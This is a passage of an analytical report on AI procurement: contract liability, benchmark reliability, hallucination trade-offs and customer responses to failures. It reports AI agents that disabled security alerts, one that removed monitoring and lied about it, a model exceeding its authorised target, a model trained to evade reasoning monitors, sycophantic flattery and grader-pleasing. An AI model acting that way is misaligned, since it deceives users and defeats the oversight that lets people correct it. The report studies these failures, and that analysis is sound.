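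The insurer then runs a pilot. It might test the model on 3,000 old claims and find no serious mistakes. By the rule of 3/*n*, there could still be 500 letters with serious mistakes among the 500,000 sent each year. Real use also brings problems that a tidy trial leaves out. Gartner analyst Rita Sallam says limited tests create "a dangerous illusion of safety" (*Scaling AI Means Closing the Risk Gap*, 2026).

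Lawyers then settle who pays if something goes wrong, and a year or more later the insurer decides whether to renew. Sweeney warns that introductory prices can look generous for three years before the renewal cost surprises the buyer.

Several departments usually have a say in the purchase. Heyman (2026), in *Cross-Functional AI Risks Are Driving Security Purchase Decisions Well Beyond the CISO*, advises security vendors to win over the whole buying committee, because the security chief is no longer the only person responsible for AI risks. A committee gives a worried lawyer or risk officer a chance to delay a deal. But many companies skip most of this review because they get a model through a cloud marketplace or inside software they already use.

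### What decides the choice

Much of the public evidence on what buyers care about comes from people with something to sell. *AI越来越聪明，大模型却要为安全买单了* (张, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, relays the impressions of an employee of a Chinese AI company. The employee said customers used to judge a pilot by how good the answers were, but now also check whether the model can carry out real tasks stably and under control, then pick the seller that does best. According to the employee, customers commonly delay signing, ask for another evaluation or go to a rival because of safety.

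This is one anonymous seller's view, but it suggests that buyers act on what a pilot can reveal, which is mostly everyday reliability.

Buyers also change suppliers. SaaStr's *Who's Winning Enterprise AI Now* cites Enterprise Technology Research figures on the share of companies that use a model and plan to keep using it. Over twelve months, that share rose 128% for Claude and 48% for Gemini, and fell 8% for OpenAI. These are relative changes, so going from 10% of companies to about 23% would be a 128% rise. The figures show that large customers can switch, but not whether they did so because of safety, price or better coding performance.

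Corporate buyers are under pressure to show results quickly. BriefGlance's *CIOs Face Mid-2026 Deadline to Prove AI Value or Risk Job Fallout* summarises a study by Dataiku, a company that sells AI software. In it, 71% of chief information officers (CIOs) thought they had until mid-2026 to show measurable value from AI or face budget cuts and risks to their jobs, and 85% expected their pay to depend on measurable AI outcomes. It is much easier for a CIO to show the board how many hours a model saved than to show that an accident was avoided.

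In the same study, 74% regretted at least one major choice of AI supplier or platform in the previous 18 months. The figure doesn't distinguish a CIO who overpaid from one whose model leaked data.

Gibson (2026), in *AI risk is rising faster than AI value*, reports that CIOs and IT leaders told Gartner that AI risk was growing faster than AI value in their organisations. Second-hand reports attach a figure of 86% to this finding, but Gibson's account of Gartner's statement gives no percentage.

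An executive can be very worried about AI risk without wanting anything that would make a lab's model safer. Gartner's advice on closing the "risk gap" covers cost, cybersecurity and trustworthiness, and Gartner considers runaway costs the most immediate problem. *Gartner warns of new AI-related risks* (Gibson, 2026) describes another Gartner survey, of 308 risk managers, auditors and senior executives. Their third most worrying issue was "AI strategy miscalculation", which is mainly a fear of choosing the wrong plan.

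The worry hasn't slowed adoption much either. According to Gibson, Gartner surveyed over 2,000 CIOs and technology executives and found that 71% of organisations expected to deploy agents within 12 months, while 21% had the governance for them in place. The comparison is a little unfair because it sets planned deployment against existing governance. Even so, at least 70% of the organisations planning to deploy agents didn't yet have that governance.

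### What buyers mean by safety

In purchasing documents, "safety" mostly means protecting the buyer from harm. 张 reduces customers' questions to three demands: limits on the model's permissions, monitoring of what it does, and a way for the customer to verify that the controls work. Data-Mania's list covers test results, monitoring in use, governance, data handling and deployment.

Data protection gets a lot of attention. In *Big Tech's top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much*, Nolan (2026) reported in July that several executives and investors feared that AI labs were gaining too much access to their customers' businesses. A company has reason to care about data protection if it thinks a lab may learn its trade secrets and then compete with it.

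The table sorts some typical questions by how much a good answer would reveal about alignment.

| What the buyer asks | What a good answer protects | What it reveals about alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read our data, and will you train on it? | The buyer's secrets and its clients' privacy | Nothing |
| How often does the service go down? | The buyer's operations | Nothing |
| What can the model touch, and who approves risky actions? | The systems connected to it | Very little, though limits reduce the damage a misaligned model can do |
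| How often does it get our tasks right? | The buyer's work | A little, if poor alignment causes errors that the buyer notices |
| Has anyone tried hard to make it misbehave? | The buyer, its users and some outsiders | Something, if the tests are good and the model doesn't behave differently in them |

A lab could give excellent answers to the first four questions even if its model had a hidden goal. One kind of safety also sometimes interferes with another. A buyer that insists on keeping its prompts private makes it harder for the lab to spot misuse or a rare failure spread across many customers, and some customers resist monitoring to protect that privacy.

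### Red-team reports in tenders

The last question in the table comes closest to alignment. A red-team report records tests in which people or programs try to make a system misbehave. According to 张, 8% of companies' requests for proposals for AI now require such a report, up from 1.6% a year earlier.

张 took the figure from a July 2026 episode of the podcast B2B SaaS Talks, which attributed it to a quick Gartner survey. The sample size and question wording matter a lot when the numbers are this small. If the survey had covered 125 requests, the rise would have been from two to ten.

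Gartner analysts Schmidt and Xu (2026) expect sellers to do more testing. In *GPT-Red Is Setting the Tone for the New Vendor AI Red Team*, they describe GPT-Red, an internal system that attacks models automatically, as a sign of a new standard, and predict that sellers who do such testing well will earn trust. But if the survey figure is taken at face value, customers still didn't ask for a report in 92% of requests.

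Asking for a report is also different from asking for a good one. Suppose the insurer compares two labs, with marks out of ten:

| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 9 | 8 |
| Price | 7 | 7 |
| Red-team results | 3 | 9 |

If the insurer only checks that each lab submitted a report, both pass, Lab B gets no credit for its better red-team results, and Lab A wins on performance. If the insurer gives performance a weight of 50%, price 40% and red-team results 10%, Lab A scores 7.6 and Lab B scores 7.7. So even a small weight can change the decision, if the insurer can tell a red-team result that deserves a 3 from one that deserves a 9.

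That is hard when each lab chooses its own tests. A lab that hires skilled attackers for two months may find more faults than one that runs an easy test for a day, and so publish a worse-looking report. An insurer that marks labs down for every fault they admit would reward labs for running easy tests.

### What the standard contracts promise

After the tests, lawyers review the contract, where three terms matter most. A warranty is a promise about the product, a liability cap is the most one side can recover from the other, and an indemnity is a promise to cover someone's costs if an outsider sues.

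Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* provide the service "as is". Anthropic does not warrant that its models' outputs are accurate, complete or free of errors. The customer must judge whether an output suits its purpose, including whether a person should review it, and must tell its own users to check factual claims before relying on them.

OpenAI promised slightly more in the May 2025 version of its *Services Agreement*, namely that the service would match its documentation in all material respects. But it did not guarantee accuracy and made the customer solely responsible for evaluating the output.

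Both contracts limit what the customer can recover to the fees it paid in the previous 12 months, with a few exceptions. OpenAI replaced its agreement in January 2026. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, the new version keeps the 12-month limit.

Suppose the model misreads one clause in thousands of the insurer's policies, and correcting the errors costs $9 million. Under Anthropic's terms, the insurer would first need a legal ground for its claim, which is difficult when the lab never promised accuracy. If the claim succeeded, the insurer could recover at most $2 million, and nothing for lost business. If the contract were three months old, the limit would be about $500,000.

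If the chance of such an error is 1 in 50 each year, the insurer's expected annual loss is $180,000 and the lab's expected liability is at most $40,000. So even if the claim always succeeded, the lab would have less than a quarter of the full incentive to prevent the error.

The table shows who carries some of the main risks under the two sets of standard terms.

| What goes wrong | Anthropic | OpenAI (May 2025 version) |
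|---|---|---|
| The model gives a wrong answer | No warranty of accuracy | No warranty of accuracy |
| An outsider sues the customer over intellectual property | Anthropic defends the customer and pays, with exceptions | OpenAI defends the customer and pays, with exceptions |
| An outsider sues over some other harm from the customer's product | Anthropic promises no indemnity | OpenAI promises no indemnity, and the customer must cover OpenAI's costs |
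| The lab breaks its promise of confidentiality | Up to 12 months' fees, excluding lost profits | Up to 12 months' fees, which can include lost profits |
| The lab suspends the service | The lab has no liability for the losses | The lab will use reasonable efforts to give notice |

The labs take on much of the risk only for intellectual property, and their promise to do so isn't subject to the liability cap. Corporate lawyers understand copyright claims, which concern something the lab did, such as choosing its training data. This shows that buyers can get a lab to accept liability when the risk is familiar and it is clear who caused it.

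Security comes second. Neither lab may train on business customers' content by default. OpenAI agreed to supply an independent security audit once a year on request, and to let customers leave if OpenAI materially weakened its security measures. It gave them no such right if a new model is less honest or easier to misuse, unless the change also makes the service materially less functional. Neither lab promises anything about alignment in its warranty and liability clauses.

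OpenAI's contract also requires deployers to indemnify OpenAI for harm to outsiders, so if someone sues OpenAI over a product a deployer built with its model, the deployer pays. In Tsoy's model, such a clause makes no difference to safety, because deployers know what accidents cost them and fees adjust. A real deployer that underestimates the danger will accept the clause for too small a discount, and the lab will bear little of the cost.

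Some deployers pass the warning on to their customers. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* lists three software contracts that bind customers to Anthropic's terms and repeat its advice to check factual claims independently. The person left to check those claims may be the one least able to do so.

The buyer also bears the risk of losing the model altogether. Anthropic can suspend access if it reasonably believes that the customer has broken its rules, the service is under attack, or providing the service would be illegal or materially more expensive. It can also end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to cut off global access to two of its main models, according to The Stack's *Microsoft CEO warns over concentrated AI model dependency, "hollowed out" firms*.

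AI labs are not unusual in this. ConductAtlas' *Exclusion of indirect and consequential damages* finds similar exclusions in the terms of 292 of the 352 platforms it tracks. A reasonable argument for these exclusions is that a lab doesn't know whether a customer will use an answer to write a birthday message or to approve a $9 million payment, so it can't set a price that covers both. The customer knows what is at stake and can decide how carefully to check. This argument is strong only for errors that checking can catch.

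Large customers can also negotiate their own terms. The insurer might ask for a higher cap, a warning before each new version or a right to keep using the old one. So the standard terms are a better guide to what an ordinary business gets than to what a lab's largest customers get.

### Building safeguards around the model

A company can limit what a model is able to do instead of asking the lab for a safer one. *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*, in The Next Web, reports that Microsoft's chief executive advised companies in October 2026 to treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or come under an attacker's control. As 张 describes the advice, companies should assume from the first day that the model has been compromised, isolate it, and keep an emergency stop, rather than rely only on the developer's assurances.

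Nadella has also compared agents with employees. The Executive Brief's *Satya Nadella says AI agents need identities, permissions, and audits like employees* also lists sandboxes, which are closed environments where an agent can work without touching anything else. Microsoft tells customers to give each agent only the access it needs, always confirm who or what is asking for access, and design systems on the assumption that attackers will get in.

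For the insurer, this could work as follows:

- The model gets its own account, which can open the claim it is working on but not the whole database.
- It can draft a letter but can't make a payment.
- A person approves any offer above $10,000.
- The system records every action in a log that the model can't edit.

The last precaution matters because a control gives little protection if the model can switch it off. 张 reports that OpenAI disclosed an incident in which one of its agents, working on an internal task, switched off automatic alerts to the security team. In another incident, an agent removed a monitoring system and then lied about it when an employee asked.

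This is sensible advice, although Microsoft gains from it because it sells identity and access management tools. Gartner gives similar advice. *Gartner says CIOs must apply the brakes on AI* (Martins, 2026) reports that Gartner analyst Daryl Plummer suggested CIOs apply "brakes" such as stricter rules on data use or limits on access to models. Gartner also tells companies to spend at least twice as much on data, governance, security and staff skills as on the AI tools themselves. So customers may be willing to pay a good deal for safety, but much of the money goes to their own staff and to suppliers other than the labs.

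Building their own safeguards can also reduce what buyers will pay the lab for a safer model. Suppose unwanted actions by the model would cost the insurer $1 million a year. A safer model that halved this loss would be worth $500,000 to the insurer. But if the insurer first spends $200,000 on safeguards that stop 80% of the loss, only $200,000 of losses remain, and the safer model is worth $100,000.

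Suppose the lab has 1,000 customers like this one, and the safer model would cost it $150 million a year. With the safeguards in place, customers would pay at most $100 million for the safer model, so the lab doesn't build it. That is the right decision if only the customers count. Their total costs are $400 million with the safeguards and would be $650 million with the safer model and no safeguards. But if the safer model would also spare outsiders $100 million of harm that the safeguards don't reduce, the lab's decision costs society a net $50 million.

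The safeguards cannot prevent some harms. The insurer's access rules don't stop a fraudster from using the same model through another account. They also don't detect a letter that is wrong but looks normal, or affect what an agent does inside the lab that trained it. OpenAI's two incidents happened during the company's own work, where customers had no controls to apply.

Safeguards can also make a buyer more demanding. An insurer that logs every action is much more likely to notice that a new version tries forbidden things twice as often, and it can then complain or leave. In the reputation model, this raises *d*, the chance that a careless lab gets caught. APMdigest reports on a Gartner survey in which organisations that regularly audited their AI systems were over three times more likely to get high value from generative AI. This suggests that checking and commercial success go together,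 though successful firms may simply have more money for audits.

### How much a renewal is worth

Corporate buyers are stronger than the strict limits in their contracts make them look, because a customer can leave without proving anything. If the lab keeps 40% of the insurer's $2 million a year as profit, losing the insurer for five years costs it $4 million. That is twice the most it would owe in damages, and the lab would lose this profit even if the insurer had no legal claim.

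A lab's biggest customers have far more power. Suppose a lab has 40 customers that each pay $50 million a year, and it makes a $20 million profit on each. A safety improvement that costs $30 million a year pays for itself if it stops two of them from leaving. So only two of the 40 have to care enough to leave, and the other 38 get the improvement too, as does every small business and consumer who uses the same model.

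This is the strongest argument that corporate buyers can discipline AI labs, and the evidence supports parts of it. Large companies run pilots, delay deals and switch between labs. They can also prepare to leave, and Nadella has urged companies to make sure they can easily replace their main model, The Stack reports. Sweeney makes the same point from experience. When a major database supplier stopped developing software for a type of server in 2011, customers had no alternative, and although they had contracts, a contract compensates a customer only after the damage has happened.

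The threat works only for faults that customers can see, and longer contracts may weaken it. Software Strategies Blog relays a Gartner forecast that multi-year commitments will lock in 75% of revenue from models like these by 2030, up from 20% in 2025. A company that signs for three years can negotiate hard beforehand, but then has to accept several new model versions that it never tested. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, a customer that ended the contract early without cause had to pay the rest of its minimum commitment immediately.

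Gartner also expects the two largest sellers to take 85% of this revenue in North America and in the Asia-Pacific region by 2030. A buyer unhappy with one of them would then have only one other large seller to turn to, and switching would not fix a weakness that both share.

It is still unclear whether customers already reward safety when they renew their contracts. 张 found no public evidence that any lab's safety spending had led to higher prices or more secure renewals, although some people in China's AI industry say that safer products can sell for more.

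## Do advertised benchmark scores tell buyers about reliability and safety?

Before a company pays for a pilot, much of what it knows about a model comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score and compare models. Labs publish dozens of benchmark scores with each new model. The scores are free, and a purchasing manager can read a table of them in five minutes.

### What two launch tables report

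OpenAI's September 2026 launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes 40 rows of scores. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, for a model released two months later, has 14. The table below sorts the rows by what they measure. A row counts as reliability only if it measures errors directly, and as safety or alignment if it measures harmful or unauthorised behaviour.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
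|---|---|---|
| Capability rows | 34 | 14 |
| Reliability rows | 1 | 0 |
| Safety and alignment rows | 5 | 0 |
| Capability rows with a rival's score | 26 | 11 |
| Other rows with a rival's score | 1 | 0 |

This sorting is a little unfair to the labs, because a model that finishes 70% of its coding tasks instead of 50% is also more reliable in the ordinary sense. But a buyer can't tell from the score whether the model failed obviously on the other 30% or produced bad work that looked finished.

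OpenAI's only reliability row is an "internal hallucination benchmark", on which the rate fell from 12.2% for the previous model to 4.2% for Astra. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Elsewhere in the post, OpenAI describes a test of how often the model misstates its own abilities, on which Astra also did about three times better than its predecessor. If the two tests are the same, the row doesn't show how often Astra makes mistakes about law or medicine.

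The safety results look impressive. In one test, the previous model went beyond its authorised target in 48.2% of runs, compared with none for Astra. OpenAI also opens by calling Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", so it evidently thinks that alignment helps attract buyers.

These safety rows are of little use to a buyer choosing between labs, though. Only one of the five includes rivals' scores, and OpenAI designed the tests. Astra also improved on its predecessor in every safety row that allows the comparison. OpenAI is more candid in the capability rows, several of which show Astra scoring below a Claude model. OpenAI acknowledges in the text, but not in the table, that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, based on tests that asked the model to evade monitoring.

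Even capability is hard to compare across labs. Only three tests appear in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's tables under the same name and version. On one of these, Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, GPT-6 Astra scores 64.6% in OpenAI's table and 68.1% in Anthropic's. A buyer can't tell whether different settings, a later rerun or something else explains the gap.

Some of the scores also come from versions that most buyers can't use. Three of the 14 results on the Fable page are for Claude Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer safeguards, which Anthropic offers only to organisations it has approved. Astra scored 100% on the test of attacking software after OpenAI switched off its safeguards, and the version on sale won't write such attacks. Both labs disclose this. A high score on that kind of test is also a warning to outsiders, because the ability would be as useful to a criminal as to a security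 team.

Safety gets less prominence than capability in launch posts. OpenAI put five charts at the top of the Astra post, all about capability. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* led with better results for fewer tokens, and its safety section comes just before the one on prices. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also leaves safety until near the end. Capability and cost are easier to turn into a headline than safety. For example, OpenAI said the new Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).

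### What the system cards add

Labs put most of their safety results in a system card, a long technical report released with the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has about 23 pages on alignment and about 27 more on how well a monitor can catch bad behaviour by reading the model's reasoning. It includes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, a company that studies deception in AI systems.

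The section on hallucinations is about one page long. Some of the alignment tests, such as one with a broken search tool, are also relevant to hidden errors. But the card adds much more information about safety than about reliability, the opposite of what one would expect if labs wrote these documents mainly for business customers.

System cards can contain bad news that a table of scores would not show. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated alignment risk as low, up from very low. A bank about to give either model access to its payment systems would want to know about the increase.

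Buyers can get this information as soon as a model is released. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for example, came out on the same day as the model. But a company that decides quickly may rely on a wrong number. OpenAI (2026) records in a change log that it corrected GPT-6 Astra's results on HealthBench, a medical test, because it had set the test up wrongly. The correction came 19 days after the date on the card.

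Few buyers can check a system card for themselves. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes a research centre's comparison of cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The centre assessed how transparent and verifiable the cards were, but did not test the models.

### Old problems, faulty tests and special settings

A model may score well on a benchmark because its training data included the problems. SWE-bench Verified, long the standard benchmark for AI programming, consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The model writes a fix, and automatic tests check whether it works. The problems and their solutions were public, so they could end up in training data.

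In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Prior exposure raises scores and faulty tests lower them, so correcting a score requires knowing the size of both effects. The faults also interact, because a test that accepts only solutions close to the original fix favors a model that has memorized that fix over one that works out a different but equally good solution.

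Benchmark scores can depend heavily on the age of the problems. In OpenAI's launch table, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses known software flaws, but 39% on a version that OpenAI built from flaws of the previous three months. The older GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The newer flaws may be harder, so memorization of the older ones need not explain the whole drop. But Astra's score was about a quarter higher than Sol's on the older flaws and about seven times as high on the newer ones. OpenAI published both sets of results, and a buyer who saw only the first would have misjudged both models.

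Scores also depend on the settings used in testing. OpenAI reports each model's best score across effort levels, which control how much the model reasons before answering. It gave Astra extra instructions on one coding test, and it warns that results may differ slightly from what ChatGPT users get. The top setting can be expensive. *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, ranks the model first on the firm's overall index, at an average of $26.54 and 44 minutes per task. An insurer with 500,000 letters to write will choose a cheaper setting, where the advertised scores may not apply.

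### Publishing the best of many tries

Labs can also test several versions of a model and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It found that Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4, and that labs could withhold weak results. The largest labs also received far more of the site's data than others, which could help them train models to please its voters.

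A lab can profit from submitting many versions of a model and publishing only the best score, even if the versions differ only by luck. Suppose a lab submits 27 equally good versions, and chance moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will on average be about 20 points above that version's true level. New votes would pull it back down, but many buyers look at the leaderboard during launch week.

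The site's operators replied that their policy on private testing was public and open to every lab, and that the paper contained factual errors and a flawed simulation. A Google DeepMind researcher disputed the number of tests the paper attributed to Google. Several of the paper's contributors worked for Cohere, which sells competing models. Meta had already faced complaints that the version of Llama 4 on the leaderboard was not the one it released. It said that it experiments with many custom variants. The operators changed their rules after those complaints, so public criticism can also make a leaderboard more trustworthy.

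### Why guessing pays

Even a fresh test with honest reporting can reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang, 2025) points out that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". On such a test, a model asked for a stranger's birthday scores better on average by guessing, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, than by admitting it doesn't know. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

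They propose taking points off for wrong answers and announcing the penalty in advance. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *w* points, and the model has a chance *p* of being right. Answering is better than abstaining if

*p* − (1 − *p*)*w* > 0, or *p* > *w*/(1 + *w*)

A benchmark can award one point for a right answer, deduct *w* points for a wrong one, and give zero for not answering. If *w* is 0, a model maximizes its expected score by always guessing. If *w* is 1, it should answer only when its answer is more than 50% likely to be right, and if *w* is 9, only when it is more than 90% likely. A hospital would want a higher *w* than a pub quiz team, but ordinary benchmarks set *w* to zero.

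Artificial Analysis runs a factual test, AA-Omniscience, that penalises wrong answers. It also publishes a "hallucination rate", which measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it doesn't know the answer. The rate is a share of the questions the model failed to get right, so 59% doesn't mean 59% of all its answers are wrong.

A lab can evidently build a model that answers many questions correctly but often gives a wrong answer when it should decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which was second only to Fable 5.2 in the share of questions it got right. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first on the same test for accuracy and 15th for avoiding hallucination.

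Google's Gemini 4 models guess much less than Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Carbon, compared with 50% for each of the other two. These rates depend on the questions, however. A month earlier, on the previous version of the test, Argon's rate was 15% and GPT-6 Astra's was 51%. Buyers should therefore expect different rates on their own questions, though a gap this large between two models is unlikely to vanish.

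### When the lower score is the better buy

Suppose a buyer with 100 questions is choosing between two models. Model A answers 60 correctly and guesses wrongly on 59% of the other 40. Model B answers 50 correctly but guesses wrongly on 4% of the other 50.

| Out of 100 questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 50 |
| Wrong answers | 23.6 | 2 |
| "I don't know" | 16.4 | 48 |
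| Share of the answers given that are wrong | 28% | 4% |

An accuracy table puts A ten points ahead. B gives up 10 right answers to avoid 21.6 wrong ones, so it is the better buy once a wrong answer costs more than 10/21.6, or about 0.46, of what a right one earns. If a right answer is worth $10, the totals are:

| Cost of a wrong answer | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $600 | $500 |
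| $4.63 | $491 | $491 |
| $10 | $364 | $480 |
| $50 | −$580 | $400 |

B's frequent "I don't know" answers may also waste users' time. If each one wastes $2 worth, the break-even cost of a wrong answer rises from $4.63 to about $7.56. A law firm that would have to withdraw a filing because of one invented case should still pay more for B, despite its lower score.

The choice between real models in September 2026 was closer. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon got 50% of the questions right and GPT-6 Astra got 63%. Their hallucination rates were 15% and 51%, so they gave about 7.5 and 19 wrong answers per hundred questions. Argon was therefore better for buyers who lose more than about 1.14 times as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one. The firm's overall score for the test weighs right and wrong answers about equally, so the two models scored almost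 the same, with 42 for Argon and 43 for Astra.

A model with a higher hallucination rate can still be the better choice for a buyer. When Google went from Argon to Carbon, the hallucination rate rose from 4% to 11%, but the share of right answers rose by 10 points. Carbon gives only about 2.5 more wrong answers per hundred questions, so Argon is the better buy only if a wrong answer costs the buyer nearly four times what a right one earns. To compare models, companies need the hallucination rate, the share of right answers, and some idea of what their own mistakes cost, but launch tables rarely report both of the first two.

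### One try and many tries

Average scores also don't show how consistently a model answers. Kelly and colleagues (2026) at Google built *Humanity's First Exam* from 544 questions that are easy for people, starting from questions that some model had got wrong. The best five of the 18 models they tested answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 86% when a model had to be right every time, over repeated tries and slightly different versions of each question.

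Either figure may be the useful one, depending on the job. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors were random, it would get five tries in a row right about 86% of the time and finish a 20-step task with no mistakes only about 54% of the time. If it instead always failed on the same 3% of questions, its consistency would stay at 97%. A company would much prefer that, because it could identify those questions and send them to a person.

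Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure how well a model performs at its best and hide how badly it performs at its worst. In their exam, 73% of wrong answers came from errors in perceiving images. A buyer that works only with text might therefore find models more reliable than the overall score indicates, while one that scans handwritten forms might find them less reliable. The exam's questions are also deliberately awkward, so a 14% failure rate on them doesn't predict how often a model will fail at ordinary office work.

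Customers quickly notice some kinds of unreliability. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* that GPT-6.2 Astra launched with excellent scores, but early testers reported that it got into unproductive loops and ended tasks too soon. OpenAI thought that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements. Ten days after the launch, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that most feedback was negative. Mowshowitz thinks the model is very good at producing what an AI grader will like, which may not be what the user wanted.

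OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had more work to do on making its models nice to work with, and said it would prioritise this in its next releases. This is how a market should correct a misleading score, and it worked here because users could see the fault within days.

### An error rate in an advertisement

Sellers sometimes advertise reliability figures that buyers may have trouble checking. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals an AI system that summarised patients' conditions and treatment for medical staff. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. At least four large Texas hospitals had given the company patient data.

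The Texas attorney general found that the error rates Pieces advertised were likely inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. In a September 2024 settlement, Pieces agreed to explain how it defines and calculates any such figure in its marketing, or to rely on an independent auditor. Pieces paid no fine, denied wrongdoing and said it had represented its error rate accurately.

Without trustworthy evidence from the seller, a hospital would have had to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to confirm the advertised rate, by the rule of 3/*n*. It would also have had to agree with Pieces on what counts as severe. Such a claim is tempting for a seller because it attracts safety-minded buyers and is almost impossible for any one of them to test. Pieces was a deployer, not a frontier lab, but a lab that advertised a very low error rate would face the same temptation. A state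 enforcing consumer law brought the public challenge, so the case is poor evidence that customers can police such claims themselves.

### What independent testers have changed

Buyers are better informed than they would be with only the labs' announcements, because Artificial Analysis publishes its hallucination rate measurements for free and the press reports them. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) covered Carbon's launch for a business technology site. The site's summary of the article mentions the rise in Carbon's hallucination rate, so a manager who reads only the news would have seen it.

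Independent tests can also reveal faults that a launch post leaves out. OpenAI presented GPT-6.2 Sol as smarter than GPT-6.1 Sol, and Artificial Analysis agreed that it was better overall. But the new model scored 3 points lower on Artificial Analysis's coding index because its answers to questions about software more often left out key facts, which a busy customer would miss.

Some evidence suggests that benchmark rankings can reward a lab for being careful. Artificial Analysis attributed Argon's good overall ranking partly to its lower hallucination rate, so making a model that guesses less helped Google place near the top of a widely read table. The reward is modest, because the factual test is one of nine in the overall index, and GPT-6.2 Astra came second with a hallucination rate of 59%.

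The tests are improving. Artificial Analysis now builds most of its index on private questions, which models are less likely to have met in training. In October 2026, the coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0, which grades AI-written software on whether the people who run the project would accept it. That standard is much closer to what an employer wants than passing automatic tests. Fable 5.2 had the best score in Anthropic's table, at 49.1%, so buyers can see that even this model's work would often need changes. Anthropic put that score in the first row, which suggests that a lab will advertise a demanding test if it outscores its rivals.

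Independent testing is most developed for the qualities that business customers already pay for. The nine tests in the Artificial Analysis index cover knowledge, science, coding and office work. None measures how well a model resists fraudsters or whether it behaves the same way when nobody is checking, so improving either would not raise a lab's ranking.

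## How have customers responded to safety failures and to safeguards?

Customers can learn that a lab is careless from a public failure, as well as from a benchmark or a pilot. But reputation keeps a lab careful only if customers then leave. Since 2025 several labs have had public failures, and one has learned how much monitoring its business customers will accept.

### The update that flattered people

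On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version praised users' bad ideas and encouraged their doubts and anger. People complained and mocked it online, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI corrected the flattering update quickly, but customers had helped to cause the problem. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that it had tried the update on a small share of users, who seemed to like it, and launched it even though some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. It had also begun training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks weakened the part of the training that limited flattery.

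The episode had no visible effect on ChatGPT's growth. OpenAI reported 500 million weekly users at the end of March 2025 and about 700 million in early August, so even if some people left over the episode, far more joined.

A less flattering model also annoyed some of OpenAI's customers. In August 2025 the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and enough subscribers protested that it brought the old model back for paying users within days. The protesters were a small minority. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement in January 2026, it said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day.

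### Do people prefer flattery?

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong, Korbak and colleagues (2023) studied the human ratings that labs use to train models. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people would prefer. People sometimes chose a well-written answer that confirmed their mistake over a correct one, though they chose the correct one more often.

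In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee, Khadpe and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models giving personal advice endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, a flattering model left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They still rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

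Customers may also fail to recognise flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues (2025) had people discuss political topics with chatbots. Participants enjoyed the agreeable chatbots more and considered them unbiased, but thought the ones that disagreed with them were biased.

These experiments are short, and someone who gets bad advice for a year may eventually notice. Business buyers also have reason to dislike flattery, since a model that approves every draft contract is no use to a law firm. But for consumers, the usual way of measuring demand can favor the worse model. If a lab shows two versions of a model to 1,000 people and 550 prefer the flattering one, that version wins by 100 votes. It wins even if it encourages five of the 1,000 to stop taking their medicine, which would make the honest version plainly better.

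### Grok lost a contract and then got one

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, published antisemitic posts on the social network X. Millions of people could see them, and xAI apologised within days.

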